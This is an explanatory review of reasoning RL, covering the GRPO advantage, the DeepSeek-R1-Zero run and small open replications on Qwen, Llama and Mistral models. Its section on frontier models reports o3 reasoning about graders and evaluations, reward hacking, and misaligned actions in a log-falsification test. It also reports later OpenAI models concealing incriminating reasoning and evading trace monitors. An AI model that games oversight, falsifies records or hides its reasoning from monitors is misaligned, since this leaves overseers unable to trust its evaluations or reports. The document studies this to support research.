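# What small open replications of reasoning RL can explain about frontier training

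## Reasoning RL and the DeepSeek-R1-Zero run

Reasoning RL, also called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), is a way of training large language models. The model writes out its reasoning, gives a final answer, and earns a reward if a program finds the answer correct. The method suits mathematics, programming and other subjects where software can check answers.

OpenAI announced o1, an early and prominent model of this kind, in September 2024 but disclosed little about its training. In January 2025 DeepSeek, an AI company based in Hangzhou, published its recipe and results in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). One of its models, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, had learned to reason from rewards alone, with no worked solutions to imitate. During training its responses grew longer, it began to stop and reconsider its own steps, and it sometimes switched between English and Chinese mid-solution. Within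 weeks other researchers were repeating the recipe on far smaller models, and they have since used those runs to argue about why such behaviours appear.

### How a training step works

Developers first pretrain a base model to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) across a very large body of text. The base model can continue a passage plausibly, but it has not yet been trained to follow instructions or reason at length. Developers usually apply supervised fine-tuning (SFT) next, which trains the model to imitate example responses, and then reinforcement learning (RL). DeepSeek skipped SFT for R1-Zero, an approach known as zero RL. Its researchers suspected that human solutions would narrow what the model tried, partly because people tend to leave their checking and second thoughts out of a written answer.

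Each step begins when the training software places a question in a fixed template. DeepSeek's template describes a conversation between a user and an assistant, in which the assistant first thinks the problem through and then answers, with each part in its own pair of tags. DeepSeek left out any advice to check the work or try a second method, to see what training would produce without hints.

The model then samples several complete responses to the same question. Each response is called a rollout, and the reasoning before its final answer is called the chain of thought, or trace. Sampling is random, so the rollouts differ, and on a moderately difficult question some will be right and some wrong.

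A rule-based program scores the rollouts. For a mathematics problem, it compares the final answer with a reference answer and awards 1 for a match and 0 otherwise. For a programming problem, it runs the code against test cases. DeepSeek added a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning inside the proper tags. Neither reward depends on the quality of the reasoning, so a rollout that reaches the right answer through a bad argument gets the same reward as one with a sound derivation. DeepSeek left proofs out of the mathematics questions because their correctness is hard to determine automatically. It also chose not to score rollouts with a second neural network because it had found that models learn to exploit such a network's flaws during large-scale training, a failure called reward hacking.

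The software then updates the model's parameters to make better-scoring rollouts more likely and worse-scoring ones less likely, and repeats the process with new questions.

### The GRPO advantage

"Better" and "worse" need a baseline. A reward of 1 means little on a question the model always gets right and a good deal on one it nearly always gets wrong. An older algorithm, Proximal Policy Optimization (PPO), estimates the baseline with an additional value model, typically about as large as the model in training. DeepSeek used Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which does without the value model and compares each rollout with the others for the same question. If a group of G rollouts earns rewards r₁ to r_G, the advantage of rollout i is

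$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\mathrm{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

Suppose the model produces four rollouts, of which only the first is correct, so that the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25. The squared deviations are 0.5625 for the correct rollout and 0.0625 for each of the others, which average to 0.1875, and the square root of that gives a standard deviation of 0.433. The correct rollout therefore has an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one has −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58. The four sum to zero, apart from rounding. (If all four rollouts also earn the format reward, every r goes up by the same amount and the advantages stay as they are.)

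When a fraction p of the group is correct, each correct rollout has an advantage of √((1 − p)/p), so correct rollouts are reinforced more strongly when they are rare. A single correct answer among 16 has an advantage of 3.87. If all the rollouts are right, or all are wrong, every reward equals the mean and the group gives no learning signal. A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem has about a 15% chance of solving it at least once in 16 attempts, and until it does, training on that problem does not improve accuracy. Zero RL therefore has to start from things the base model already does occasionally.

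The advantage also applies to the rollout as a whole. If the only correct response of the four contains the word "wait", the update makes "wait" more likely in that context, even if the pause did not help reach the answer. Over many thousands of rollouts, such accidents should mostly cancel out, leaving whatever tends to accompany correct answers. That can include habits that don't help produce those answers, which is a large part of why it is hard to infer the causes of R1-Zero's behaviour from the behaviour itself.

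The advantage enters a larger objective, which the training software tries to maximize:

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\Big(\min\big(\rho_i A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i,\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\Big)\right]$$

Here ρᵢ is the probability of rollout i under the current model, divided by its probability under the slightly older model that generated it. Clipping removes the incentive to push this ratio outside a set range, which keeps one batch from changing the model too much. The last term, weighted by β, penalizes distance from a reference copy of the model.

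DeepSeek's reasons for preferring GRPO were mostly practical. It compared GRPO with PPO on MATH, a set of competition problems, using a 16-billion-parameter model. PPO did considerably worse at a common default setting and came close to GRPO after careful tuning. DeepSeek also noted that PPO usually penalizes distance from the reference model at every token, and that these penalties add up, which may hold response length down. The choice of algorithm could thus affect response length, one of the behaviours at issue, apart from any effect of the reward.

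### The R1-Zero run

DeepSeek released its first account of the R1-Zero run in January 2025 and published a peer-reviewed version in *Nature* in September. The *Nature* version, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025), gives most of the settings below. The model's size and the hardware come from the appendices of *DeepSeek-R1*.

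| Setting | R1-Zero |
|---|---|
| Base model | DeepSeek-V3-Base, 671 billion parameters, of which 37 billion are active for any one token |
| Questions per training step | 32 |
| Rollouts per question | 16 |
| Batch per step | 512 rollouts |
| Training steps | 10,400 (1.6 passes through the questions) |
| Rollouts in all | about 5.3 million |
| Longest permitted response | 32,768 tokens, then 65,536 from step 8,200 |
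| Learning rate | 3 × 10⁻⁶ |
| Penalty weight β | 0.001, with a fresh reference copy every 400 steps |
| Hardware | 512 Nvidia H800 GPUs for about 198 hours |

The main test was the 2024 American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), a hard competition for high-school students in which every answer is a number. Accuracy on a single attempt rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during training, and taking the most common answer among several attempts raised it to 86.7%. The January version reported single-attempt accuracy of 71.0%, against 74.4% for OpenAI's o1, so R1-Zero was close to the best public models at the time. Most of the improvement on the MATH problems came on the hardest ones. Accuracy on the most difficult of five levels rose from about 55% to about 90%, while accuracy on the easy levels reached 90 to 95% early and stayed there.

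These effects are large and the recipe behind them is short, but the published numbers do not fully specify the run. At 32 questions a step, 10,400 steps use 332,800 questions, so 1.6 passes would imply a set of about 208,000. *DeepSeek-R1* lists only about 80,000 reasoning questions: 26,000 in mathematics, 17,000 in programming, 22,000 in science and 15,000 in logic. The list may describe the data for the later R1 model, or a filtered set, but outsiders have no way to find out.

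### Longer responses, "wait" and mixed languages

DeepSeek found that the average number of tokens per response on the training questions rose during the run from hundreds into the thousands. Guo and colleagues attribute this growth to "intrinsic adaptation rather than external modifications", although they also report a jump in length at the step where they doubled the token limit. Average length is easy to measure and compare between runs, but on its own it doesn't distinguish a careful check or a second method from plain repetition.

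The evidence for self-correction consists of a well-known anecdote and word counts. In January DeepSeek published an extract from an intermediate version of the model, working on the equation √(a − √(a + x)) = x. The model squares both sides twice, arrives at a fourth-degree polynomial, and then writes, "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here." It writes that it will re-evaluate the problem step by step and returns to the original equation. DeepSeek took the term "aha moment" from this line to describe the point in training when the model learned to give a problem more thought by reconsidering its first approach. DeepSeek also described it as an aha moment for its researchers, and as evidence of "the power and beauty of reinforcement learning".

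The extract is less impressive than its reputation suggests. After the "aha moment", the model squares both sides of the equation again, as it did at the start, and the extract ends before it reaches an answer. The extract shows the model using the language of reconsideration, but it doesn't show whether reconsidering helped.

The word counts are more systematic. Three people each proposed words that signal reflection, and DeepSeek merged their suggestions into a list of ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words rose five- to sevenfold over training. "Wait" was almost absent early on, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. By September, Guo and colleagues were defining the aha moment as a sudden increase in the use of "wait" during reflections, and they described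 it as a distinct change in the model's reasoning patterns.

I would be wary of leaning on the sevenfold figure.

Responses grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands over the same period, so the count per response would have risen a lot even if the model had used these words at a constant rate. "But" and "however" are common connectives, and a model can write "check" without checking anything. Length alone explains less of the pattern for "wait", which came late and abruptly, though the spikes began close to the change in the token limit.

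Guo and colleagues report that R1-Zero occasionally mixed English and Chinese in a single chain of thought, which they connect with the base model's training text, mostly in those two languages. They considered this a readability defect and, for the later R1 model, added a reward for keeping to one language. DeepSeek published no rate of language mixing for R1-Zero, so nobody can check whether a smaller model mixes languages as often or in the same places.

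All three observations come from one run. DeepSeek interpreted them causally, claiming that a model given the right incentives develops advanced problem-solving strategies by itself. A single training curve is consistent with that explanation, but also with several more mundane ones in which the base model, the template or the algorithm explains much of the result. Distinguishing between them requires training again under different conditions.

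### Why outsiders turned to small runs

Nobody outside DeepSeek could repeat the original run exactly, because the company kept the full training data and the training code private. It did release the weights (the trained parameters) of R1-Zero and R1, along with six smaller distilled models, which it had made by fine-tuning existing open models on R1's outputs. According to the supplement to *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, it also released code for running the models and samples of the data. About a week after the release, Neowin's *Hugging Face wants to make DeepSeek R1 fully open* reported that the full training data and training code were missing. Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, set out to rebuild them in its *Open-R1* project.

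Other developers had disclosed less. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), which announced o1, reported that performance improved steadily with more reinforcement learning, but named no algorithm, dataset or model size. OpenAI also showed users a summary instead of the raw chain of thought, citing competitive advantage among its reasons, so outsiders could not measure even simple features of the reasoning, such as how often the word "wait" appeared. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), an annual score of how much AI developers disclose, reported that the mean fell from 58 out of 100 in 2024 to 40 in 2025, with training data and training compute among the least disclosed subjects. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the decline* adds that Meta published no technical report for Llama 4 and that Google published its report for Gemini 2.5 late.

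DeepSeek put the R1-Zero run at 101,000 GPU-hours, or $202,000 at a rental price of $2 an hour. This excludes the base model, which cost roughly $6 million according to Scientific American's *Secrets of DeepSeek AI Model Revealed in Landmark Paper*. The run was cheap by a company's standards but would strain a university group's budget, particularly if the group wanted to repeat it ten times with one thing changed each time. Using the finished model also takes a lot of hardware. Hugging Face found that 16 high-end GPUs could handle only eight requests to R1 at once, and moved to 32 to generate text with it. The same Hugging Face post lists TinyZero, a replication on a 3-billion-parameter base model, whose makers advertised the aha moment for under $30.

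Small runs are popular because they cost several thousand times less than large ones, but that does not make them informative about large ones. An early attempt to draw conclusions from them came when DeepSeek was suspected of training R1 on outputs from OpenAI's models. Lewis Tunstall, a Hugging Face engineer who reviewed the *Nature* paper, told Scientific American that he could not be certain DeepSeek hadn't done so, but that replications by other laboratories suggested the recipe was good enough without those outputs. His argument is reasonable but limited, because the replications provide evidence about whether reinforcement learning can produce strong reasoning, not about what produced it in R1.

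### From small runs to large ones

The general problem, then, is when a behaviour seen in a small run explains the same behaviour in a large one. König, Pawelczyk and colleagues (2026), in *Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research*, offer a useful way to state it. Call the training recipe ψ, a change to it a, and the measured outcome y. The effect of the change is

$$\tau(a, y; \psi) = \mathbb{E}[y(a) \mid \psi] - \mathbb{E}[y(\varnothing) \mid \psi]$$

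that is, the expected outcome with the change minus the expected outcome without it. For R1-Zero, a might be the removal of the format reward and y the average response length. Training frontier language models now takes tens of thousands of GPUs, so researchers measure the effect under some cheaper recipe ψ′ and hope that it resembles the effect under ψ. Whether it does is a question of external validity.

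A small experiment with enough repeated runs and a proper control can establish that a change caused a difference in the small model. But König and colleagues point out that no number of small experiments can establish that the effect holds at scale; somebody has to check with larger runs. They also observe that predictions tend to fail across different training recipes, and replications of R1-Zero usually change the base model, the questions and the length limit along with the size. Small models also can't help explain a behaviour that appears only above some threshold of capability.

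DeepSeek had the same difficulty early in development, when it tried the method on a 7-billion-parameter model and a 16-billion-parameter one. Neither improved meaningfully on AIME, and their responses became repetitive as they lengthened. Models of 32 billion parameters and up did improve, and in the supplement DeepSeek advises researchers testing reinforcement learning from scratch to use sufficiently large models. However, the supplement also includes a 7-billion-parameter model that improved. After about 10,000 updates, a version of Qwen2-Math-7B, an open model specialized in mathematics, scored 22.3% on AIME 2024, compared with 7.9% for the instruction-tuned release of that model. The method thus worked on one model and failed on another of about the same size, which suggests that what a base model has already learned may matter as much as its size.

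## What is observed in frontier models and their training runs

Since the R1-Zero run, researchers have reported several more oddities in the traces of frontier models. Some traces lapse into gibberish, some use ordinary English words with nonstandard meanings, and some contain long passages about how a grader will score the answer. Most of these reports describe finished models, but a few follow one model through its checkpoints (copies saved during training), which makes them more useful for finding causes. To explain frontier training with a small replication, researchers need to know which oddities are real and at what stage of training they appear.

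### Illegible traces

The broadest survey is Jose's *Reasoning Models Sometimes Output Illegible Chains of Thought* (2025), which covers 14 models. R1, R1-Zero and QwQ (a reasoning model from Alibaba) often mixed nonsensical phrases, random words and non-English characters into their traces, but wrote their final responses in coherent prose. Anthropic's Claude models were notably more legible. Traces became less legible on harder questions, and among models trained in the same way, larger ones tended to be less legible.

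For the R1 test, Jose took 100 graduate-level science questions from GPQA Diamond and removed the answer choices to make them harder. R1 answered each question three times, and GPT-4o scored the traces, giving higher scores to less legible text. R1 averaged 4.30 and R1-Zero 4.59, compared with 3.78 for QwQ and about 3.3 for the distilled versions of R1.

Jose also tested whether the illegible text contributed to the model's accuracy. He cut traces off at a threshold of legibility and had the model answer from what remained, and accuracy fell by 53%. Some of that drop may be due to the shorter traces rather than the loss of illegible words. Removing an equal amount of legible reasoning would help separate the two effects. Jose noted in online discussion that removing words the model normally uses also puts it in an unfamiliar situation, which could itself lower accuracy.

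The R1 result did not replicate. Because R1's weights are public, many companies sell access to it, and some set it up better than others. In *R1 CoT illegibility revisited* (2026), the pseudonymous researcher nostalgebraist reran Jose's code with one substantive change, sending the questions to Novita instead of Targon, the company Jose had used.

| R1 on the same 100 questions | Targon (Jose) | Novita (nostalgebraist) |
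|---|---|---|
| Average illegibility | 4.30 | 2.28 |
| Correct | 36.6% | 40.5% |
| Partially correct | 23.1% | 30.8% |
| Incorrect | 40.3% | 28.8% |

No trace from Novita scored above 5, whereas Jose had reported that 29.4% scored above 7. On the questions where Targon's traces were worst, averaging 7 or more, 78% of Targon's answers were wrong, compared with 48% of Novita's. Both companies apparently ran R1 at the same reduced numerical precision, so precision does not explain the difference. nostalgebraist concluded that Targon's copy was probably defective. Jose found this "pretty convincing" and conceded that bad setups had contaminated his results and left some of the paper's claims without good evidence. He still considers the truncation test interesting and thinks, though without much confidence, that the QwQ results depend less on the choice of company.

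The correction to R1's score also affects comparisons with other models. If the distilled models' score of 3.3 is right, R1 is more legible than the much smaller models distilled from it, the reverse of the reported trend with size. But faulty hosting could have inflated their scores too. R1-Zero's score is also in doubt, because nostalgebraist reran only R1, and the two models originally scored nearly the same even though DeepSeek had trained R1, but not R1-Zero, to write readable traces. The gap between Claude and the open models probably shrinks as well, because Anthropic has far more control over how Claude runs.

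### Odd words in o3

The traces of o3, a reasoning model that OpenAI released in 2025, are stranger, and a hosting company can't have caused this because OpenAI ran the model itself. *Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) quotes a passage that runs "vantage illusions parted illusions overshadow illusions illusions marinade" and then repeats "overshadows", "illusion" and "disclaim" more than ten times. In another trace, a similar loop ends with "Ok I'm going insane", after which the model resumes the task in fairly normal English.

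These passages come from a study in which OpenAI and Apollo Research, an AI safety organization, tested whether o3 would scheme, meaning covertly pursue aims its developers did not intend. The words were more common when o3 answered GPQA questions than in the tests, so the unusual setting does not account for them. "Overshadow" appeared up to 60,000 times as often as in ordinary web text.

The timing of the unusual vocabulary is clearer for o3 than for any other closed model, because OpenAI had saved checkpoints from part of o3's capabilities RL, the stage before any safety training that aimed to make the model better at tasks. The scheming study found that unusual terms became more frequent over this stage. OpenAI's *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026) adds that some words changed their meaning. Early on, o3 rarely wrote "watchers",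 "scoreboard" or "aggregator". Later it used them more often, and increasingly to refer to something outside the scenario, such as whoever might be monitoring or scoring it. This is language drift, the movement of traces away from ordinary human usage. It is harder to spot than gibberish, and Schoen and Nitishinskaya needed extensive manual review to find these terms.

The meaning of "Redwood" drifted in a similar way. Redwood Research is an AI safety organization, but o3 used its name loosely in connection with deception, evaluation or alignment. In five of the scheming tests, o3 wrote "Redwood" more often than "OpenAI". METR, an organization that evaluates frontier models, noticed that GPT-5 also used the name this way. METR's published excerpts from GPT-5 and GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also contain "marinade" and "illusions". These models may not be independent cases, because OpenAI could have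 built them on the same base model as o3 or trained them on o3's traces.

Bronson Schoen, who worked on both studies, attributed the worst of the repetitive loops to o3's safety training, which included SFT on traces. After OpenAI released a few traces from a version of o3 that predated this training, Schoen reported that strings such as "disclaim disclaim illusions" were dramatically rarer in them. This surprised Schoen, who had understood that safety training had little effect on legibility. The evidence is thin, since Schoen gave no rates and outsiders can read only a handful of the traces. But if Schoen is right, the most famous examples of o3's strangeness are poor evidence about what RL does, and their absence from a small zero-RL run doesn't mean the replication failed.

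1a3orn lists six possible causes of such text, several of which could operate at once. The odd words might form a more efficient private language, in which case removing them should hurt performance a lot. They might instead be accidents of credit assignment, reinforced by RL because they happened to occur in successful rollouts, and removing them should then have little or no effect on performance. Filler might also help the model get unstuck by pushing a stale line of reasoning further back in the text. Or word meanings might drift because nothing keeps them fixed. "Watchers" appears to serve a function, unlike fourteen consecutive "disclaims".

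### Foreign words in Codex

A later OpenAI model, GPT-5.3-Codex, shows language mixing of the kind DeepSeek described in R1-Zero. According to OpenAI's system card, Apollo Research found that tokens in non-Latin scripts made up 0.55% of the model's reasoning, compared with 0.016% for GPT-5 and 0.012% for a version of GPT-5.2. Apollo also found that the foreign words often made sense in the English sentences around them, and that they were more frequent when the reasoning had degenerated into repetitive loops.

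A count of foreign-script characters is much easier to reproduce than a legibility score from another model, and anyone replicating R1-Zero can make one. It misses some language mixing, such as a switch into Spanish. The roughly 34-fold increase from GPT-5 is hard to attribute to noise, but the trend was not steady, since GPT-5.2 came after GPT-5 and had slightly less foreign script. More RL therefore can't explain the increase by itself, and OpenAI has not said what else changed.

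### Reasoning about graders and oversight

Schoen and Nitishinskaya mainly study metagaming, their term for reasoning about feedback or oversight that is not part of the task's scenario. For example, a model asked to repair a program might consider whether hidden tests will run after it submits its work. Metagaming is broader than evaluation awareness, in which a model recognizes that it is being tested. It also includes reasoning that leaves open whether the situation is a test, and reasoning that is wrong about how the work will be scored.

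A language model flagged metagaming in traces from successive o3 checkpoints. On alignment evaluations, which test whether a model behaves as its developers intend, the share of traces that mentioned being in such an evaluation rose from 2% to 20.6% during capabilities RL. OpenAI was not training o3 on such tests at the time. The share stayed at zero on difficult engineering tasks, but metagaming in the broader sense increased on both sets of tasks.

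Two further comparisons make this stronger evidence than DeepSeek's counts of reflection words. In one test, o3 had to record measurements that exceeded a permitted limit, under pressure to falsify the log. Metagaming rose steadily over training while the length of the reasoning stayed about the same, so longer reasoning cannot explain the rise. In another test, OpenAI told o3 that it was being evaluated and that scoring above a threshold would block its deployment. Talk of evaluation increased over training in this version, but not when OpenAI reversed the rule so that scoring *below* the threshold would block deployment. This comparison is properly controlled, but it varies only the test and not the training, so it can show what triggers the behaviour in o3 but not which part of the training instilled it.

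Schoen and Nitishinskaya found little support for the idea that o3 learned to think about graders because it was cheating successfully (reward hacking). Successful reward hacking stayed very low across the training environments while this thinking increased. They hypothesize that thinking about what earns a reward is useful for many tasks, so large amounts of RL on a capable model will tend to select for it. They report the same increase in more recent runs. Late in training, o3 also searched its environment more often for a supposed grader, and in many of the alignment tests its rate of misaligned actions either rose or stayed about as high as before.

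What happened after capabilities RL depended heavily on the test:

| Test | Metagaming late in capabilities RL | Metagaming in released o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Coding task with no solution | 62.1% | 58.3% |
| Questions where a high score blocks deployment | 23.5% | 54.5% |
| Pressure to falsify a log | 54.9% | 2.7% |

The rate of misaligned actions in the falsification test also fell, from 95.2% to 0.7%. Schoen and Nitishinskaya could not tell whether o3 had stopped thinking about oversight or had stopped writing about it, so the drop is not clear evidence that safety training succeeded. Metagaming is rare in ordinary use. They confirmed it in about 0.01% of conversations in a sample of OpenAI's internal coding traffic and about 0.03% of ChatGPT's turns in another sample. Researchers who train and test a replication on ordinary mathematics problems might easily miss it.

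According to the news site Forkast, OpenAI found more written metagaming in GPT-5.6 Sol than in GPT-5.5. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) distinguishes a narrower behaviour, oversight gaming, in which the model acts on its metagaming reasoning in a way that undermines the meaning of the test result. GPT-6 Astra was also better than its predecessor at controlling what it wrote in its traces and less likely to include incriminating information. It could sometimes evade OpenAI's monitors, though mostly in tests that instructed it to try. Apollo told the newsletter Transformer that with this much evaluation awareness, low rates of misbehaviour are not substantial evidence that the model is aligned or misaligned.

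OpenAI published its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) in November. According to Mowshowitz's summary of its safety overview in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of evaluation awareness than GPT-6 Astra and was better at evading trace monitors in some tests. These results compare finished models, so unlike the o3 checkpoints, they cannot link the change to RL. But they do make trace counts harder to trust. When a model has some control over what it writes, a count of written metagaming depends on both how often the model considers its grader and how often it reveals this in writing, and one could rise while the other falls.

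### Whether drift is the default

Researchers disagree about whether the language of reasoning traces drifts by default when a developer rewards only correct answers and does nothing else to influence the traces. Some, including Schoen, expect it to drift and suspect that developers with readable traces have put pressure on them. Others, including nostalgebraist and 1a3orn, doubt this and think particular training choices explain much of what OpenAI's models do. Neither side argues that models invent a whole new language from nothing, and both think the repetitive loops are probably useless.

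R1-Zero supports the default view, since DeepSeek applied no pressure for readability and the model mixed languages. In the comments on 1a3orn's article, Jose also cited Grok 4 and, to a lesser extent, QwQ. Another commenter quoted a report on an open-weight coding model, in which Meta observed that gibberish usually earns lower rewards and declines at first, but can increase later "when some successful gibberish trajectories get reinforced". DeepSeek's language reward for R1 also supports the default view, because keeping the model to one language slightly reduced its performance.

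Those on the other side point out that no other developer's models write like o3. nostalgebraist describes R1's typical GPQA trace as long but fluent throughout, while o3's begins oddly and soon descends into "vantage parted illusions land". The same side says that the Gemini, Qwen, GLM and Kimi families also write in much more ordinary English, and that some of these models are more capable than o3 or probably received more RL. If outcome rewards reliably corrupted traces, more models should show the damage.

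Both views can cite Claude's legible reasoning traces as evidence, but Claude is not an example of RL with the traces left alone. Anthropic has said that it directly supervised the traces of earlier models during RL and stopped with Claude 4.5, but that it still fine-tuned the newer models on their predecessors' traces before RL. It is unclear whether the supervision targeted readability specifically. The newer models' traces remained legible. A sceptic of the default view can argue that a legible starting point is enough to keep traces legible through RL. A defender can reply that the newer models inherited the effects of the earlier supervision, and that Anthropic also accidentally exposed traces to its reward graders in some training episodes.

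If defenders of the default view can attribute any legible model to undisclosed pressure, no legible model can count against that view. Outsiders know something about the pressure in only one case, o3's safety training, and there it apparently made the traces less legible. But sceptics can just as easily attribute any illegible model to a poorly designed training run, and neither side can inspect the runs in question.

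There is fairly good evidence so far that o3's vocabulary drifted during capabilities RL, but only weak evidence that this happens in general. The idea that a model's starting point affects drift seems the most promising to pursue, because small runs can test it directly by fine-tuning a copy of a base model on legible traces, then giving the copy and the original the same RL.

### Limits of observation from outside

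As with o1, ChatGPT users see only summaries of the traces. Developers who use the models through OpenAI's API receive the raw reasoning, but in encrypted form, as *Let's talk about encrypted reasoning* (2026) explains. Summaries are likely to remove the wording that a study of drift would need.

Outsiders know even less about the training. The data and training section of the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* mentions reinforcement learning and describes its benefits in general terms, but does not specify the algorithm, the number of steps or the order of stages. Elsewhere, OpenAI credits the model's better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading during RL. Any of these could affect the traces, and researchers running a small replication cannot reproduce a stage they do not know about. Before Schoen's report, attributing o3's loops to RL would have been reasonable.

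Selection is also a problem, because developers decide which traces to release and the strangest ones circulate most widely. The o3 studies are better than most because they include word frequencies, and the scheming study usually included randomly chosen examples beside the striking ones. For most other closed models, readers have only excerpts and can't tell whether the behavior in them is common or rare.

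Even with complete traces, outsiders would have no control run, meaning a second model trained the same way except for a single change. Comparing o3's early and late checkpoints helps, because it rules out safety training, which had not yet begun, as the cause of the new vocabulary. But it does not separate the effect of the reward from that of the choice of tasks, the starting model or anything else about the run. To do that, OpenAI would have to train o3 again with one of them changed, at close to the original cost. Researchers working with models of a few billion parameters can afford to run both versions several times.

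## Repeating the R1-Zero recipe on small open models

Most of the first replications started from Qwen2.5, Alibaba's family of open models. Qwen2.5 is strong for its size, but its base models often check and revise their work before any RL. If such a model reconsiders its steps after RL, it may have already had the habit. To separate the effects of RL from habits the base model already had, researchers have repeated the recipe on other model families and, more recently, on models with public training data.

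### Ten base models, one recipe

*SimpleRL-Zoo* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2025) provides the broadest comparison, applying zero RL to ten base models. Five were general Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 to 32 billion parameters. The others were the specialized Qwen2.5-Math-7B, Llama-3.1-8B, DeepSeek-Math-7B, Mistral-7B and Mistral-Small-24B. Each model trained with GRPO on about 8,000 problems from MATH and GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. For each question, the software sampled eight rollouts of up to 8,192 tokens each and gave a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise.

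Zeng and colleagues say they used the same hyperparameters for all ten models, which is nearly true. According to their appendix, weaker models trained on easier problems, four models had a simpler prompt, and the penalty for distance from the reference model was ten times as strong for models above 14 billion parameters. Comparing one model before and after training is still fair, but comparing Llama-3.1-8B with Qwen2.5-7B is harder because their training problems and prompts also differed.

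Average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks rose for all ten models, including from 11.3% to 29.2% for DeepSeek-Math-7B and from 45.9% to 61.9% for Qwen2.5-32B. Responses grew longer in nine of them, with DeepSeek-Math-7B's going from about 300 tokens to over 1,200 in 80 training iterations. The exception was Qwen2.5-Math-7B, which improved from 37.2% to 59.5% without its responses getting longer. Zeng and colleagues suggest that its context window of about 4,000 tokens left little room for longer responses, and that the MATH problems were too easy for it. Someone who had trained only this model might have concluded that reasoning RL does not lengthen responses.

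Average length can also mislead by rising when a model's responses break down, which on a plot looks like the growth that DeepSeek reported. Zeng and colleagues therefore tracked the share of responses that hit the token limit and the average length of those that ended normally. For most models, under 5% hit the limit, and the normal responses grew steadily. Mistral-7B hit the limit often, and when the researchers read its responses, they found gibberish in a mixture of languages. The gibberish can't have filled every response, at least at the checkpoint they scored, because accuracy on GSM8K had risen from 21.2% to 75.0%.

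To see what the extra text contained, Zeng and colleagues had GPT-4o label responses to OlympiadBench, a set of competition problems. It looked for four behaviours:

- backtracking, or abandoning an approach after finding an error
- verification, or checking an intermediate result
- subgoal setting, or dividing a problem into smaller steps
- enumeration, or working through the possible cases

Mistral-Small-24B changed the most, with verification and backtracking rising from nearly 0% of its responses to about 50%. In one example, the trained model substitutes its first solution back into the original expression. The solution fails, so the model writes "let's try another possibility" and reaches the right answer. This example illustrates self-correction better than DeepSeek's "aha moment" extract.

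In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, verification and enumeration became three to four times as common, from low starting rates. In the two smallest Qwen models, the main change was in subgoal setting, which became four to five times as common, though verification also increased. Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B showed all these behaviours from the start and barely changed, even as their responses got longer. Mistral-7B rarely showed them at any stage.

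The same reward produced a dramatic aha moment in one base model and almost none in another. Size alone cannot explain the difference, because Qwen2.5-32B changed less than the smaller Mistral-Small-24B, and Qwen2.5-7B changed less than DeepSeek-Math-7B, which is the same size.

### Keywords and labels

Zeng and colleagues also counted words, as DeepSeek had done, searching DeepSeek-Math-7B's responses for expressions such as "wait", "recheck" and "alternatively". The counts stayed low and nearly flat throughout training, while the frequency of the behaviors GPT-4o labeled rose clearly. When they read the responses, they found many checks that used none of the keywords, including one where the model recalculates a dot product before using it to find an angle. Word counts can therefore miss self-correction as well as exaggerate it.

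GPT-4o may have labelled too generously, because the prompt told it to "actively identify and emphasize beneficial behaviors" and longer responses gave it more to find. The flat results for Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen2.5-32B are some evidence that length alone does not inflate the labels, although these models started high and had less room to rise.

### Longer runs on Qwen2.5

In *Open-Reasoner-Zero*, Hu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained four Qwen2.5 models, with 0.5, 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, on about 129,000 problems. They used PPO instead of GRPO and dropped the penalty for distance from a reference model. Reward and response length rose at every size. In the 7B run, both accelerated suddenly around step 680, which Hu and colleagues call a "step moment".

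Hu and colleagues also looked for five expressions, including "wait," and "however,", and measured the average length of correct responses that contained at least one. That length jumped at about the same step, and it exceeded the overall average throughout training. They infer that the model spends more "thinking time" when it reflects. But a longer response is more likely to contain any given word, so some gap would appear even if the words had nothing to do with reflection. The measure also doesn't show how common reflective responses were. As more direct evidence, the researchers read responses from before and after step 680 and found more pronounced reflection afterwards. They did not know what caused the jump in length.

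Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), at the Chinese technology company Kuaishou, did count reflective responses. In *SRPO*, they trained Qwen2.5-32B on mathematics for 840 steps and then added programming. They searched its responses for phrases that suggest rechecking ("double check"), hesitation ("wait", "but", "maybe") or exploration ("another approach"). These phrases were rare early in training and became steadily more frequent. The counts have the same weaknesses as DeepSeek's. The paper's examples are more persuasive, particularly one in which the model solves a mathematics problem and then, unprompted, writes a program to check the result.

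Zhang and colleagues also found that the growth in response length depended on the subject of the training problems. Training on mathematics alone consistently lengthened responses. Training on programming alone lengthened them little, and the model often wrote code without reasoning first. Mixing the two subjects also limited growth, and it produced lower scores than training in stages. A replication that used only programming problems might therefore have missed the growth in response length, one of R1-Zero's best-known behaviours. SRPO provides little evidence about language mixing, another of those behaviours, because its reward function deducted 0.1 for it.

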